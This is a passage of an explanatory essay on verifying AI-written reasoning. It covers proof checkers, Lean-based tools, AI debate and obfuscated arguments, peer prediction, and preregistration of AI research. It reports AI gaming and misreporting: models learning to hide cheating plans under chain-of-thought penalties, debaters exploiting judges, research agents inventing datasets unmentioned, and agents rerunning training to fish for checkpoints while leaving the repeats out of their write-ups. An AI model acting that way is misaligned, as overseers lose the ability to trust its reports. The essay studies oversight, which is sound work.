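Ten invalid proofs are too few to show that the method is reliable. A checker that missed a quarter of invalid proofs would still catch ten in a row about 6% of the time. The three false alarms may matter less than they seem if the checker reports why it stopped. An author can answer "I could not confirm that this group is linear" in one sentence, but "this proof is invalid" is wrong and gives the author nothing to work on.

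### Do smaller models suffice?

People with many arguments to check would like to use cheap models. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* compares GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were leading models in early 2026, with four smaller ones that anyone can download. All six judged olympiad-level proofs that people had already graded. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for the small Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models accepted more flawed proofs and more often changed their verdict when the researchers asked about the same proof three times.

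The wording of the instructions could matter more than the size of the model. A prompt with instructions to grade strictly step by step reduced GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3% because the model rejected many correct proofs. The researchers suggest that a model looking at one step at a time can miss how the rest of the proof resolves an apparent problem. For example, a proof by contradiction starts from an assumption that it later shows to be false.

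When models accepted a flawed proof, they had often either repeated its faulty reasoning or invented the missing argument themselves. One prompt makes use of the second tendency by telling the model to repair the proof, then mark the original wrong if the repair was more than trivial.

No single prompt caught every error, and the prompts best at finding errors wrongly rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs. The researchers therefore combined 12 verdicts, five from a general prompt and seven from specialised ones, and accepted a proof if at least eight were favourable. On one collection, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, slightly above that of the leading models.

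Smaller models with good prompts therefore seem adequate for olympiad problems, which use mathematics that appeared many times in these models' training. Research proofs are harder to check because they may use mathematics missing from a model's training, and no prompt can supply the missing knowledge. In the test on 21 proofs, the whole-proof check failed on unfamiliar mathematics.

### Tying written steps to Lean

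Lean could give firmer verdicts on individual steps, but an AI translating a whole argument into Lean may silently repair the faulty part. A failed translation is also hard to interpret because, as *ProofGap* (Xie, Hui and colleagues, 2026) points out, the argument may be wrong, the translation may be wrong, or the AI may have failed to prove something true.

The third possibility is common. Xie and colleagues split textbook solutions to 3,015 exercises into 26,116 small formal tasks, all of which can be proved. An automatic solver and an AI agent, working in a simple proof language, completed only 29.6% of them. A checker that treated every unfinished task as an error would have wrongly flagged about 70% of these sound steps.

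**LeanPRM** avoids translation during checking and uses Lean only to make training data. An AI model writes each step of a proof in both English and Lean. It isn't told whether Lean accepts the step, so it can't correct its mistakes, which become the examples of bad steps. The steps before the first one that Lean rejects are labelled correct, and the rest incorrect. A second AI call tries to remove failures caused only by Lean's syntax. This produced 152,005 labelled steps without human labelling. The most common first error was an unjustified assumption, like the one in step 3 above.

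After training on these labels, Qwen3-4B labelled every step correctly in 74.7% of the test proofs, compared with 60.3% after training on PRM800K. The test proofs came from the same process as the training data, which probably helped. On olympiad proofs that people had graded, its balanced accuracy was 66.4%, compared with 57.0% after training on PRM800K. Four commercial models scored between 80.7% and 85.4% on the same measure.

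LeanPRM's labels contain many false alarms. Claude Opus 5 checked a sample without seeing the labels and disputed only one of the 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues then removed the kinds of failure that were mostly about Lean rather than the mathematics. But in the two largest categories they kept, Claude had judged 13 of 30 flagged steps sound. Four commercial models disagreed with the labels on the same 26 of the 200 test proofs, and some of those labels may be wrong.

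*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean during the check itself. A language model breaks the argument into small steps and selects the earliest one that looks suspicious, along with a few before it. The system turns these into Lean statements and tries to prove them. Small steps are important because if an argument goes from A to B and then from B to C, Lean could prove that A implies C even if one of those steps is wrong.

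A Lean proof counts as evidence only if the Lean statement matches the English one. An AI model scores the match from 0 to 1 for the premises (*P*), the conclusion (*C*) and the overall meaning (*H*), and the system combines the scores as

√(*P* × *C*) × *H*.

If a translation keeps the conclusion but only half of the premises, its score can't exceed √0.5, or about 0.71.

Wang and colleagues counted a verdict as correct only if it accepted a valid proof or identified the first faulty step of an invalid one. On 350 olympiad problems, GPT-5.4 was right 72.3% of the time when it judged proofs directly and 81.4% when it worked within FaithSieve. On 200 university-level problems, its accuracy was 75.0% and 84.5%. These scores don't separate missed errors, misplaced errors and false alarms, so they don't show how often FaithSieve rejects a valid proof. FaithSieve also lacks Lean's usual guarantee,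 because a faulty step that doesn't look suspicious may never reach Lean.

LeanSide (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) is a teaching tool for university students. A student types a proof or uploads a photograph of one, and the software translates each step into Lean and checks it. It then translates the Lean back into English so that the student can see what it checked. Claims that pass get a green mark, and the others get a yellow one with an explanation. Assumptions always get a green mark, because students may introduce them freely. A green mark beside "assume *x* is not 0" therefore doesn't mean that the assumption is valid for the question.

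Showing the student the software's interpretation is a sensible safeguard. But AI models do both translations, and an English version that looks right could still misdescribe the Lean code. Guo and colleagues studied how 23 participants used the feedback and what helped them make progress, a separate question from how often the feedback was right.

### The 940-page draft

A few hours after Alpöge announced the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo. Masullo intended it to prove a broader form of the generalised hypothesis than Alpöge's proof covered. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) described the work as "all human, with no AI" and said that Brian Conrad, a Stanford mathematician, had examined it for months and that it was "so far looking good".

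About eight hours later, Vakil added a note that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of different AI models (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). According to IANS (2026), he thought the problems would have to be resolved before anyone could accept the proof.

Some of the gaps were easy to find. APPSO's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026) lists 17 undefined references, a theorem that the draft cites but never states, and a section that consists of the note "Include section." That section was supposed to combine results about individual primes into a result about all of them, and it may be the hardest part of the proof. Masullo and Conrad already knew of scattered gaps and had wanted another year to deal with them, according to 大皖新闻's *AI六周，人类十二年* (2026).

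The speed is impressive, since few people could read 940 pages of number theory in a day. But problems are easy to find in an unfinished draft, and without a count of the real, false and missed problems, nobody can calculate a detection rate or a false alarm rate. The mathematician who blogs as Persiflage (2026), in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, did not simply accept the AI analyses, because ChatGPT "often makes serious objections to easily fixable errors". Persiflage doubted the proof anyway because of earlier rumours about Masullo's claims.

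A gap in a proof matters more the harder it is to fill. APPSO reports that a user of the forum LessWrong checked the draft with AI tools and concluded that the missing step about all primes was almost equivalent to the generalised hypothesis itself. If so, the draft left out nearly everything it needed to prove. The next day, Lean's maintainers certified Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This showed that Masullo's conclusion was true at least in that central case, but it did not fill the gaps in his argument.

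### Steps that logic cannot settle

Outside mathematics, many steps rest on something other than logic. Suppose an AI advises a town council about a footbridge:

1. The inspector reports a 4-centimetre crack in the main beam.
2. The safety manual requires closure if a crack is longer than 3 centimetres.
3. So the manual requires the council to close the bridge.
4. Repairs will take about two months.
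5. Two months of inconvenience is a price worth paying for safety, so the council should repair the bridge and not replace it.

A checker can look up the manual for step 2 and confirm that step 3 follows. Step 1 is testimony, which the checker can compare with the inspector's report but can't confirm by measuring the crack. Step 4 depends on facts about local builders that the checker may not have. Step 5 is partly a judgement about what matters to the town, and it leaves out what a replacement would cost and how long it would take.

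A checker would be more useful if it could give a third verdict besides pass and fail, such as "this depends on the inspector's measurement". Without one, it will stop at step 1 if it flags whatever it can't establish, or approve the whole argument if it passes whatever sounds plausible. FaithSieve already allows an "inconclusive" result, and the checker in the 21-proof test can leave steps open. For the footbridge, a checker with a third verdict would list what the council needs to find out or decide, and flag the one real gap in the reasoning, the missing comparison in step 5.

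Formal tools can help with steps like the third, and Guo and colleagues cite attempts to apply them to tax, law and medicine. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues hope to extend their method to arguments that a machine can only partly check.

Reporting the first faulty step works best when every step is necessary. If three independent witnesses say they saw a man in Leeds and one of them is lying, the other two still support the conclusion that he was there. An argument can also be weak without containing a faulty step, because small doubts about many claims add up. A checker that approves each claim as "probably true" will miss this unless it keeps track of the combined doubt. It will also miss contrary evidence that the writer left out, because it checks only the steps on the page.

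### Is the written reasoning the real reasoning?

An AI's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models sample multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and wrote plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern.

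Later research has found the same problem in models that write out long reasoning before they answer. These models sometimes acknowledge a hint that changed their answer, but often leave it out. Their reasoning tends to be more revealing when a problem is too hard for them to solve without writing the steps down. Training can make their reasoning less revealing. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat, it could learn to cheat without mentioning those plans. Process rewards may pose a milder version of this risk, since they teach a model to write steps that a checker will approve.

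It matters more to some readers than others whether an AI's written steps match its actual reasoning. Someone who only wants to know whether the argument works can ignore where it came from, just as they can when judging the reasons an official wrote after making a decision. Dividing by *x* without ruling out 0 is a mistake even if the AI invented the steps afterwards.

Predicting what the AI will do next requires knowing what causes its answers. Suppose a bank's AI rejects a loan application and gives reasons that fit the bank's rules, but would have approved the same application from a different postcode. The reasons might justify this rejection, but they would be a poor guide to how the AI will treat the next applicant. The bank would learn more by changing only the postcode and running the application again.

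The two purposes overlap when an argument includes claims about the AI's own work. If an AI writes "I ran the test 50 times and it never failed, so the program is probably safe to release", the conclusion depends on whether the AI ran the test. A checker can't establish that by examining the steps in the text, and would need a log that the AI could not alter.

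## Can a weaker judge decide well by hearing AI systems argue?

A checker who can question an argument's author may learn much more than one who only reads what the author chose to write, even if the author is cleverer than the checker and might be lying.

### Questioning a stronger prover

In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a prover that has unlimited computing power. The verifier must work quickly but may flip coins. Under the standard definition, given in *Notes on Complexity Theory* (Katz, 2005), an honest prover always convinces the verifier of a true claim, and no prover can convince it of a false claim more than half the time.

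Suppose two schools each have 30 pupils and a list of who is friends with whom. The two networks match if renaming the pupils in one produces exactly the other. A prover can show that they match by supplying the new names, which anyone can check. But according to Bun (2023), in *Arthur-Merlin Proofs*, nobody knows whether there is always a short, checkable proof that two networks do not match. Trying every renaming would mean checking about 10³² of them. The verifier can ask questions instead:

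1. The verifier secretly flips a coin to choose one of the two networks, then shuffles the names at random.
2. The verifier shows the prover the shuffled network and asks which school it came from.
3. The prover passes the round by answering correctly.

If the networks differ, the shuffled copy matches only one of them, and the prover can work out which. If they match, a shuffled copy of one looks just like a shuffled copy of the other, so even an all-powerful prover can only guess. A lying prover passes *k* rounds with probability 2⁻ᵏ, which is one in 1,024 after 10 rounds and about one in a million after 20. If the prover passes every round, the verifier can be almost certain that the networks differ without learning how the prover told them apart.

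The questions must involve chance. Katz points out that if the prover could predict every question, it could write out all the answers beforehand, and the conversation would be no more powerful than a written proof.

Most everyday checks expose a lie less than half the time. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) consider an organiser checking an AI's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. If the schedule must meet 50 requirements and breaks one, checking ten at random will find the problem only 20% of the time. More checks would catch more bad schedules, but because people make mistakes, they would also raise more false alarms, as in step-level checking. Zhang and colleagues derive limits on both kinds of error, but they tested the approach only with a second AI as the verifier, so nobody yet knows how reliably people would carry out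 such checks.

### Searching for one disputed step

A second AI might know which question to ask. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other before a human judge and rewarding the winner. Their central hypothesis is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

They illustrate it by counting prime numbers. Suppose one AI, Alice, says there are 26 primes from 1 to 100, when there are 25. She has to say how many are in each half of the range. Her opponent, Bob, chooses the half where he thinks she is lying, and she then splits that half in the same way.

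| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 4 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 |
| 95–100 | 2 | 1 |
| 98–100 | 1 | 0 |
| 98–99 | 1 | 0 |
| 99 | 1 | 0 |

If a total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, so Bob always has a false one to choose. The judge only has to add up Alice's numbers and notice at the end that 99 is 9 × 11. Bob made seven choices here, and a range of a trillion numbers would take about 40.

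Irving and colleagues prove that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick calculations can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with modest memory but perhaps enormous time. Without a debate, a judge checking one AI's answer can do this only for problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy because no real AI plays perfectly.

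In an everyday example from "AI Safety via Debate", Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge can now choose without comparing beaches or weather, but a judge who had stopped listening after Alice's objection would have chosen wrongly. Debate also needs some fact that the judge can confirm at the end, so it won't help a judge decide how a coin landed if only the debaters saw it.

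### How debate differs from a trial

Debate resembles a trial more than an appeal, because each side can challenge the other's evidence as it comes in. But a jury weighs all the evidence together, and a lawyer can lose one point and still win the case. In the debate game, an AI that abandons its line of argument loses, so Alice can't answer Bob by suggesting Hawaii.

The two sides in a debate can also be copies of the same model, so they are equally skilled at arguing. By contrast, many of the wrongly convicted prisoners in Garrett's study could not afford an expert to answer the prosecution's.

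Cross-examination can be stricter too. A witness who sees where the questions are heading can reinterpret an earlier answer. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano suggest saving a copy of each debater whenever it makes a statement, so that its opponent can question the copy later. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't choose the most convenient meaning for its statement.

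### False arguments that nobody can refute

Bob can tell which half contains the lie in the prime-counting game, but in other debates he may know that Alice is wrong without knowing where her argument fails. Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people on physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could often exploit this difficulty. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

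Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two primes. A quick test proves that it is not prime without finding its factors. In a slightly adapted version, Alice claims that it is prime anyway. A number that is not prime must have a prime factor no larger than its square root, so she picks some smaller number X and argues:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor up to X.
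2. It has no prime factor between X and its square root.
3. So it is prime.

The argument is valid, and Bob knows that one of the first two claims is false. But if he could always tell which half of a range contained the factor, he could find it quickly by repeatedly halving the range, and there is no known way to do that on an ordinary computer. If he guesses, the debate will almost certainly end on a number that is not a factor, and Alice will appear to be right.

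Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge, because Bob could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. The physics debates worried them more, because they could not tell the dishonest arguments from honest ones. An honest explanation for a layperson can also need dozens of steps, and a mistake in any of them could ruin it. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, one debater says it is probably sound, the other says it probably has a mistake somewhere, and almost every step the judge inspects is fine.

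They concluded that a debate can justify trust in an argument only if the argument is short enough to search for a flaw, or robust enough to hold unless many of its steps are wrong.

### Rules for arguments with hidden flaws

Later theorists have tried to stop Alice from benefiting from a flaw that nobody can find. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob gives each a probability instead of having to find the flaw. Alice then picks one of his estimates and says whether it is too high or too low, and they debate that claim next. In the RSA-2048 argument, Bob can give each of the first two claims a 50% chance. Alice has to say which estimate is too low, but she doesn't know where the factor is either.

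Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against false arguments without doing much more computation than Alice. But he can also defeat some correct arguments by giving many of their claims low probabilities. Alice can be sure of winning only with a stable argument, in which small changes to the probabilities of the smaller claims have little effect on that of the main claim. A chain of 100 steps that must all be right is unstable. The procedure rejects unstable arguments whether or not they are correct, much as a criminal court acquits when in doubt.

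An earlier version of the theorem defined stability in a way that made the proof fail. Three researchers, who are now co-authors, found and fixed the error.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler procedure for the same class of problems. Bob can either object that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors or choose one of her smaller claims to examine. Suppose everyone agrees that a statistical method is justified if most of the 99 papers about it are correct and support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If fewer than half do, the true number is at most 49, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, his chance of exposing her is at least 17 in 66, or about 26%. Ten random picks would expose her about 95% of the time.

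If Alice had said that 50 papers supported the method, a single false claim could overturn her majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under Li and colleagues' rules, she loses if he points out that her argument is too sensitive.

Debate saves more work when the smaller claims also need breaking down. If each claim splits into 99 smaller ones across three levels, an exhaustive check would cover 970,299 claims at the lowest level. If Bob has a one-in-four chance of choosing a false claim at each level, a single debate exposes a lie one time in 64, and about 300 debates expose it 99% of the time.

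This procedure also gives a stronger guarantee, that honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other debater does. The earlier guarantee against false arguments held only on average. Li and colleagues prove that no procedure can do substantially better if it can only consult human judgement and has no other information about it.

Both proofs assume that the judge decides the final small claim correctly. Mistakes in that decision could do harm if developers use the verdicts for training. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) show in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that, for some problems, a few wrong verdicts force any learner to make several times as many mistakes. They also construct problems that cooperating debaters can learn to solve but opposing debaters never can. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* points out that even when the verdict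 is correct, a debater can still manipulate the judge to some extent by choosing which truths to mention and how to present them.

### Experiments with weaker judges

Two studies from 2024 set the pattern for later experiments. Khan and colleagues had AI models debate questions about a text that the judge could not see, and found that debate helped both human and AI judges. Kenton and colleagues also tested judges who could see everything the debaters saw, and found that debate did not consistently beat asking those judges to answer the question directly. Some of the benefit in the first study probably came from debaters quoting passages the judge needed, rather than from helping the judge reason.

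Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave judges the same kind of choice without a hidden text. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological subjects. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, in three turns of up to 100 words. The human experiments had 507 participants in total, about half of whom began with a false general belief about the subject. For comparison, some judges instead questioned a single AI consultant that could be defending either statement.

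| Judge | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Debate | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | Debate | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among the debate results in this table, only those for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma 3 4B are clearly larger than chance would produce.

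The result for people is encouraging but weaker than it looks. Those who saw a debate happened to start below 50% accuracy, so they would have improved somewhat even if the debate had only made them guess again. They finished nine percentage points above those who questioned a consultant, but chance could easily produce that gap with 80 to 90 people in each group. Combining several people's verdicts after a debate, and giving confident judges more weight, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting them discuss the debate first did not help.

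*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about AI judges, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One AI proposed and defended a solution, and a second copy acted as critic. The critic could agree or disagree, so neither copy had to argue against its own assessment. A weaker model saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, then judged whether the solution was correct. The comparison condition had no critic.

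The scores below give equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. The last column shows how often judges who reached the right verdict had worked through the solution themselves.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked for itself, without → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
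| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +7.3 to +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (could be chance) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67% → 53% |

The critic helped in pairs where it recognised correct solutions better than the judge did and the judge checked its comments. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's comments instead of testing them. This explanation is still a hypothesis because there were only five pairs.

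Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference. The experiment therefore supports asking a second AI to criticise an answer more than it supports the long search that Irving and colleagues had in mind.

### Why did the AI judges respond differently?

One likely reason for the difference is the kind of evidence available to the judge. A critic of a computer program can name an input that makes it fail, and the judge can work through that input. A judge who reads two accounts of American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s can check them only against memory. The critics in Elasky and colleagues' study were also free to side with the truth, whereas Carro and colleagues always assigned one debater to defend the false statement.

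The judges' starting accuracy also differed. Most of Carro and colleagues' AI judges probably knew the facts from training and were right about 85% to 93% of the time before the debate, so they had little room to improve. That limit can't explain why Gemma 3 4B got so much worse. A small model may be easily swayed by a much stronger one, whichever side the stronger model argues for.

Cooperation may work better than debate for some questions. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) told two AI models to find the crux of their disagreement and let either change its answer. On expert-level questions, weaker judges chose the right answer 62.1% of the time after this process, compared with 49.2% after an ordinary debate. But the researchers assume that both models are broadly honest, and debate is meant for cases where one may not be.

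### What these experiments leave untested

These researchers all knew, or believed they knew, the correct answers and hid them from the judge. Known answers make the tests easier than the real problem in several ways.

On a question with a known answer, at least one debater may have learned it in training. Jiang and colleagues kept only questions where one of the two models had started with the right answer. On an open question, both debaters may be wrong, and then the judge will pick a false answer even by choosing the better argument. The debaters also won't have a text to quote from that is hidden from the judge, as they did in Khan and colleagues' study.

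Carro and colleagues and Elasky and colleagues also used existing models without training them to win debates. A model trained against a particular judge might discover obfuscated arguments or learn what that judge prefers. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which training on mathematics made debaters more accurate but also taught them to exploit the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton and colleagues found that debaters exploited the judge less than models trained on an AI judge's verdicts in the usual way. They tested tasks with answers that a computer could check and left other tasks to future work.

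### Scoring answers without a judge

Peer prediction needs neither an answer key nor a judge who can follow the argument. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapt it from methods for getting honest answers out of crowds. Several AI systems answer the same question, and each scores well if its answer helps a separate "expert" model predict what the others said. For systems A and B, A's score is

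log P(B's answer | A's answer) − log P(B's answer).

Suppose the question is why a bridge collapsed. The expert thinks there is a 20% chance that B will blame rust, and raises this to 60% after reading A's answer. If B does blame rust, A scores log(0.6/0.2) ≈ 1.1. If A had invented an earthquake and the expert's estimate had fallen to 10%, A would have scored log(0.1/0.2) ≈ −0.7. The expert earns its own reward for accurate predictions and doesn't have to know why bridges collapse.

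Qiu and colleagues prove that if everyone else is honest, no system can expect to raise its score by lying, and that no other stable pattern of behaviour gives the systems higher scores. The proof assumes that all the systems and the expert start with the same view of which answers are likely and how they are related. A second theorem instead assumes a large and varied group, but its guarantee is only approximate. Other patterns can give equally high scores. For example, if every system swapped "yes" and "no" and the expert expected it, their scores would not change.

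In the experiments, an expert with 135 million parameters provided the reward for retraining a model about 60 times its size that had earlier been trained to deceive. The larger model recovered most of its lost truthfulness. Ordinary AI judges did worse than guessing when they assessed deceptive models 5 to 20 times their own size, but peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than 100-fold.

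The method rewards a system for reporting what it believes, which may be false. If every system learned the same wrong explanation for the bridge's collapse, each would predict the others well and score highly for repeating it. Leading models often make the same mistakes. Qiu and colleagues reply that a better-informed system can still do well by helping the expert predict the others' mistakes, just as a strong student often knows which mistakes classmates will make. But this requires at least one system to be better informed than the rest.

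## Which rules of courts, journals and argument maps can be applied to AI reasoning?

Debate and peer prediction need several AI systems, but courts, journals and argument mappers have rules that an overseer could apply to just one. Researchers have tried parts of some of these rules on AI, while others are still proposals.

### Holding a system to its stated reasons

American courts uphold an agency's policy choice only on the grounds the agency gave when it made the choice. Under the same rule, an AI system's answer would be accepted only on the evidence and reasons the system stated. If an essential reason failed, the system would have to withdraw the answer, even if it could immediately offer a different reason. AI systems can produce new reasons with almost no effort, so an overseer who accepts replacements may never finish checking them.

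European law already requires companies to explain some automated decisions. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes a case in which a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied", including which personal data the company had used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, but telling the customer how different data would have changed the result may help.

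The "actually applied" requirement is much harder to meet for a language model than for a scoring formula, because the model's written reasons may have had little to do with its answer. An overseer can test a stated reason by changing it and running the case again, just as the bank could test the effect of a postcode.

The ruling is also weaker than the American rule. It entitles customers to an explanation they can challenge, but does not require the refusal to be overturned if the challenge succeeds. The American rule seems to be untested on AI.

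Either version needs a record that the system can't alter. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) tested software that compares the numbers in a scientific report with the experiment's results file and log. The software flagged all 49 reports that were inconsistent with these files, but none of the 25 in which the same false result appeared in all three places. An AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25 and gave a sound reason for 21.

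The record also has to include more than the finished report. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined two systems that do research and write papers about it. Both systems sometimes invented a dataset, or used only part of the one supplied, without mentioning it in the paper. An AI auditor looking for such flaws was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, and 74% when it also had the logs and code. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require the logs and code.

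### Deferring to a system that knows more

Appeal judges defer to a trial judge on the facts partly because the trial judge saw the witnesses. An overseer may have a stronger reason to defer to AI, because the AI may be better at judging the answers, and a reviewer who often overrules a better judge will add mistakes. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) compared how well clinicians and AI models could tell correct from flawed answers to difficult medical questions. Individual clinicians were right 58% of the time and OpenAI's o3-mini 84%, although a panel of clinicians might have done better.

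A reviewer who always defers adds nothing. People usually justify deference by pointing to a good track record, but a system can earn one only on questions whose answers somebody eventually learns. When nobody can answer a question, the overseer has to judge how closely it resembles the questions in the record.

A system can also be much better at one part of a job than another. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers and asked researchers who wrote them to review the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help. But after testing a few signals that didn't work, one agent concluded that no usable signal existed, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap". An overseer might reasonably accept such an agent's account of how its code works, but review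 from scratch whether its conclusion follows. This resembles the courts' division between fact and law, and the boundary would probably be just as hard to draw. The proposal is untested as a formal rule for AI.

Appeal judges let a finding of fact stand if it is plausible. This deference is also riskier with AI because a system trained on human approval will seldom write anything implausible, even when it is wrong.

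Courts also defer to agencies because Congress gave the agencies the power to choose. An AI system may know far more than a town council about bridges, but that doesn't entitle it to decide how much inconvenience the town should accept for safety.

### Approving the method before the result

According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas. One possibility is to treat AI-run research like a registered report, with a reviewer approving the plan before the system runs the experiment.

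*Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI journals and conferences don't require researchers to register their experiments in advance, and suggests that they should. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar case for studies in which AI systems are the participants.

Two tests from 2026 suggest why reviewing an AI agent's plan before it runs experiments might help. Kirgis and colleagues gave each agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, six days and $3,000 of model credit. Reviewers scored the two resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. David Africa, who reviewed a paper on the personalities that language models adopt, thought its results came from "post hoc choices" and that the agent had picked the main personality traits by hand. A reviewer could have raised the objection about the hand-picked traits before the agent ran any experiments.

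The agents received criticism only after they had results to defend. AI reviewers found many of the same faults in the drafts, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The agents also ignored their own plans. The one studying personalities had set aside 42 hours to explore different approaches but settled on one after five hours.

The human reviewers may have been harsher than usual because they knew that AI had written the papers and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The AI reviewers' agreement is only weak support, because the agents' own AI reviewer rejected every draft it saw and might have rejected good papers too.

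*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reports on a test in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The better attempt, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 20 runs will on average beat a typical run by almost two standard deviations. Claude Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. GPT-5.6 Sol omitted its repeats from its write-up. If an approved plan had fixed the number of runs, anyone with the logs could have spotted the extra ones.

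AI systems can follow at least the outward form of preregistration. An AI agent ran Dong's studies, in which hypotheses were registered before the first model call and five were rejected under rules set in advance. Dong acknowledges that two further analyses were not registered. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model registered its hypotheses and reported a negative result, but still failed to make a novel contribution.

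A registered plan is good evidence when an experiment takes people months. An AI system might run a small experiment in minutes, see what works and only then submit its plan. The overseer would have to control the data or the computers to prevent this. In both systems that Luo and colleagues examined, the part that chose which experiments to report had access to their scores on the final test data. Withholding those data until the system had settled its methods would prevent it from using the scores to make that choice.

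A strict plan may also make a system less likely to abandon an unpromising approach and start again, because it would need permission to change the plan. Kirgis and colleagues found that their agents already did this rarely.

### Planting errors to test the overseer

An overseer of AI can be tested with planted errors, just as a journal's reviewers can. *FindTheFlaws* contains five collections of arguments in which experts have identified the errors. The table shows how often a checker named the actual error in flawed arguments from four of these collections. The five models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably do much better.

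| Collection | Where the errors came from | Weakest model | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University-level mathematics and science | GPT-4 altered correct solutions, and people checked the changes | 48% | 75% | Not tested |
| Graduate-level science | Experts revised misleading solutions drafted by GPT-4 | 31% | 65% | Not tested |
| Medicine | GPT-4's own mistakes | 5% | 66% | 34% |
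| Programming, wrong verdict | GPT-4 argued for the wrong verdict on a program | 33% | 61% | 60% |
| Programming, right verdict | GPT-4 argued for the right verdict with faulty reasoning | 7% | 24% | 26% |

The fifth collection covers law, surgery and Lojban, with errors marked sentence by sentence. On Lojban, an expert identified 87% of the errors, and every model did much worse.

Naming the error in an argument is a stricter test than flagging the argument as flawed. On the graduate-level science questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 96% of the flawed solutions but named the right error in only 53%. It also flagged 62% of the correct solutions, so many of its correct flags may have come from a tendency to flag solutions whether or not they were flawed.

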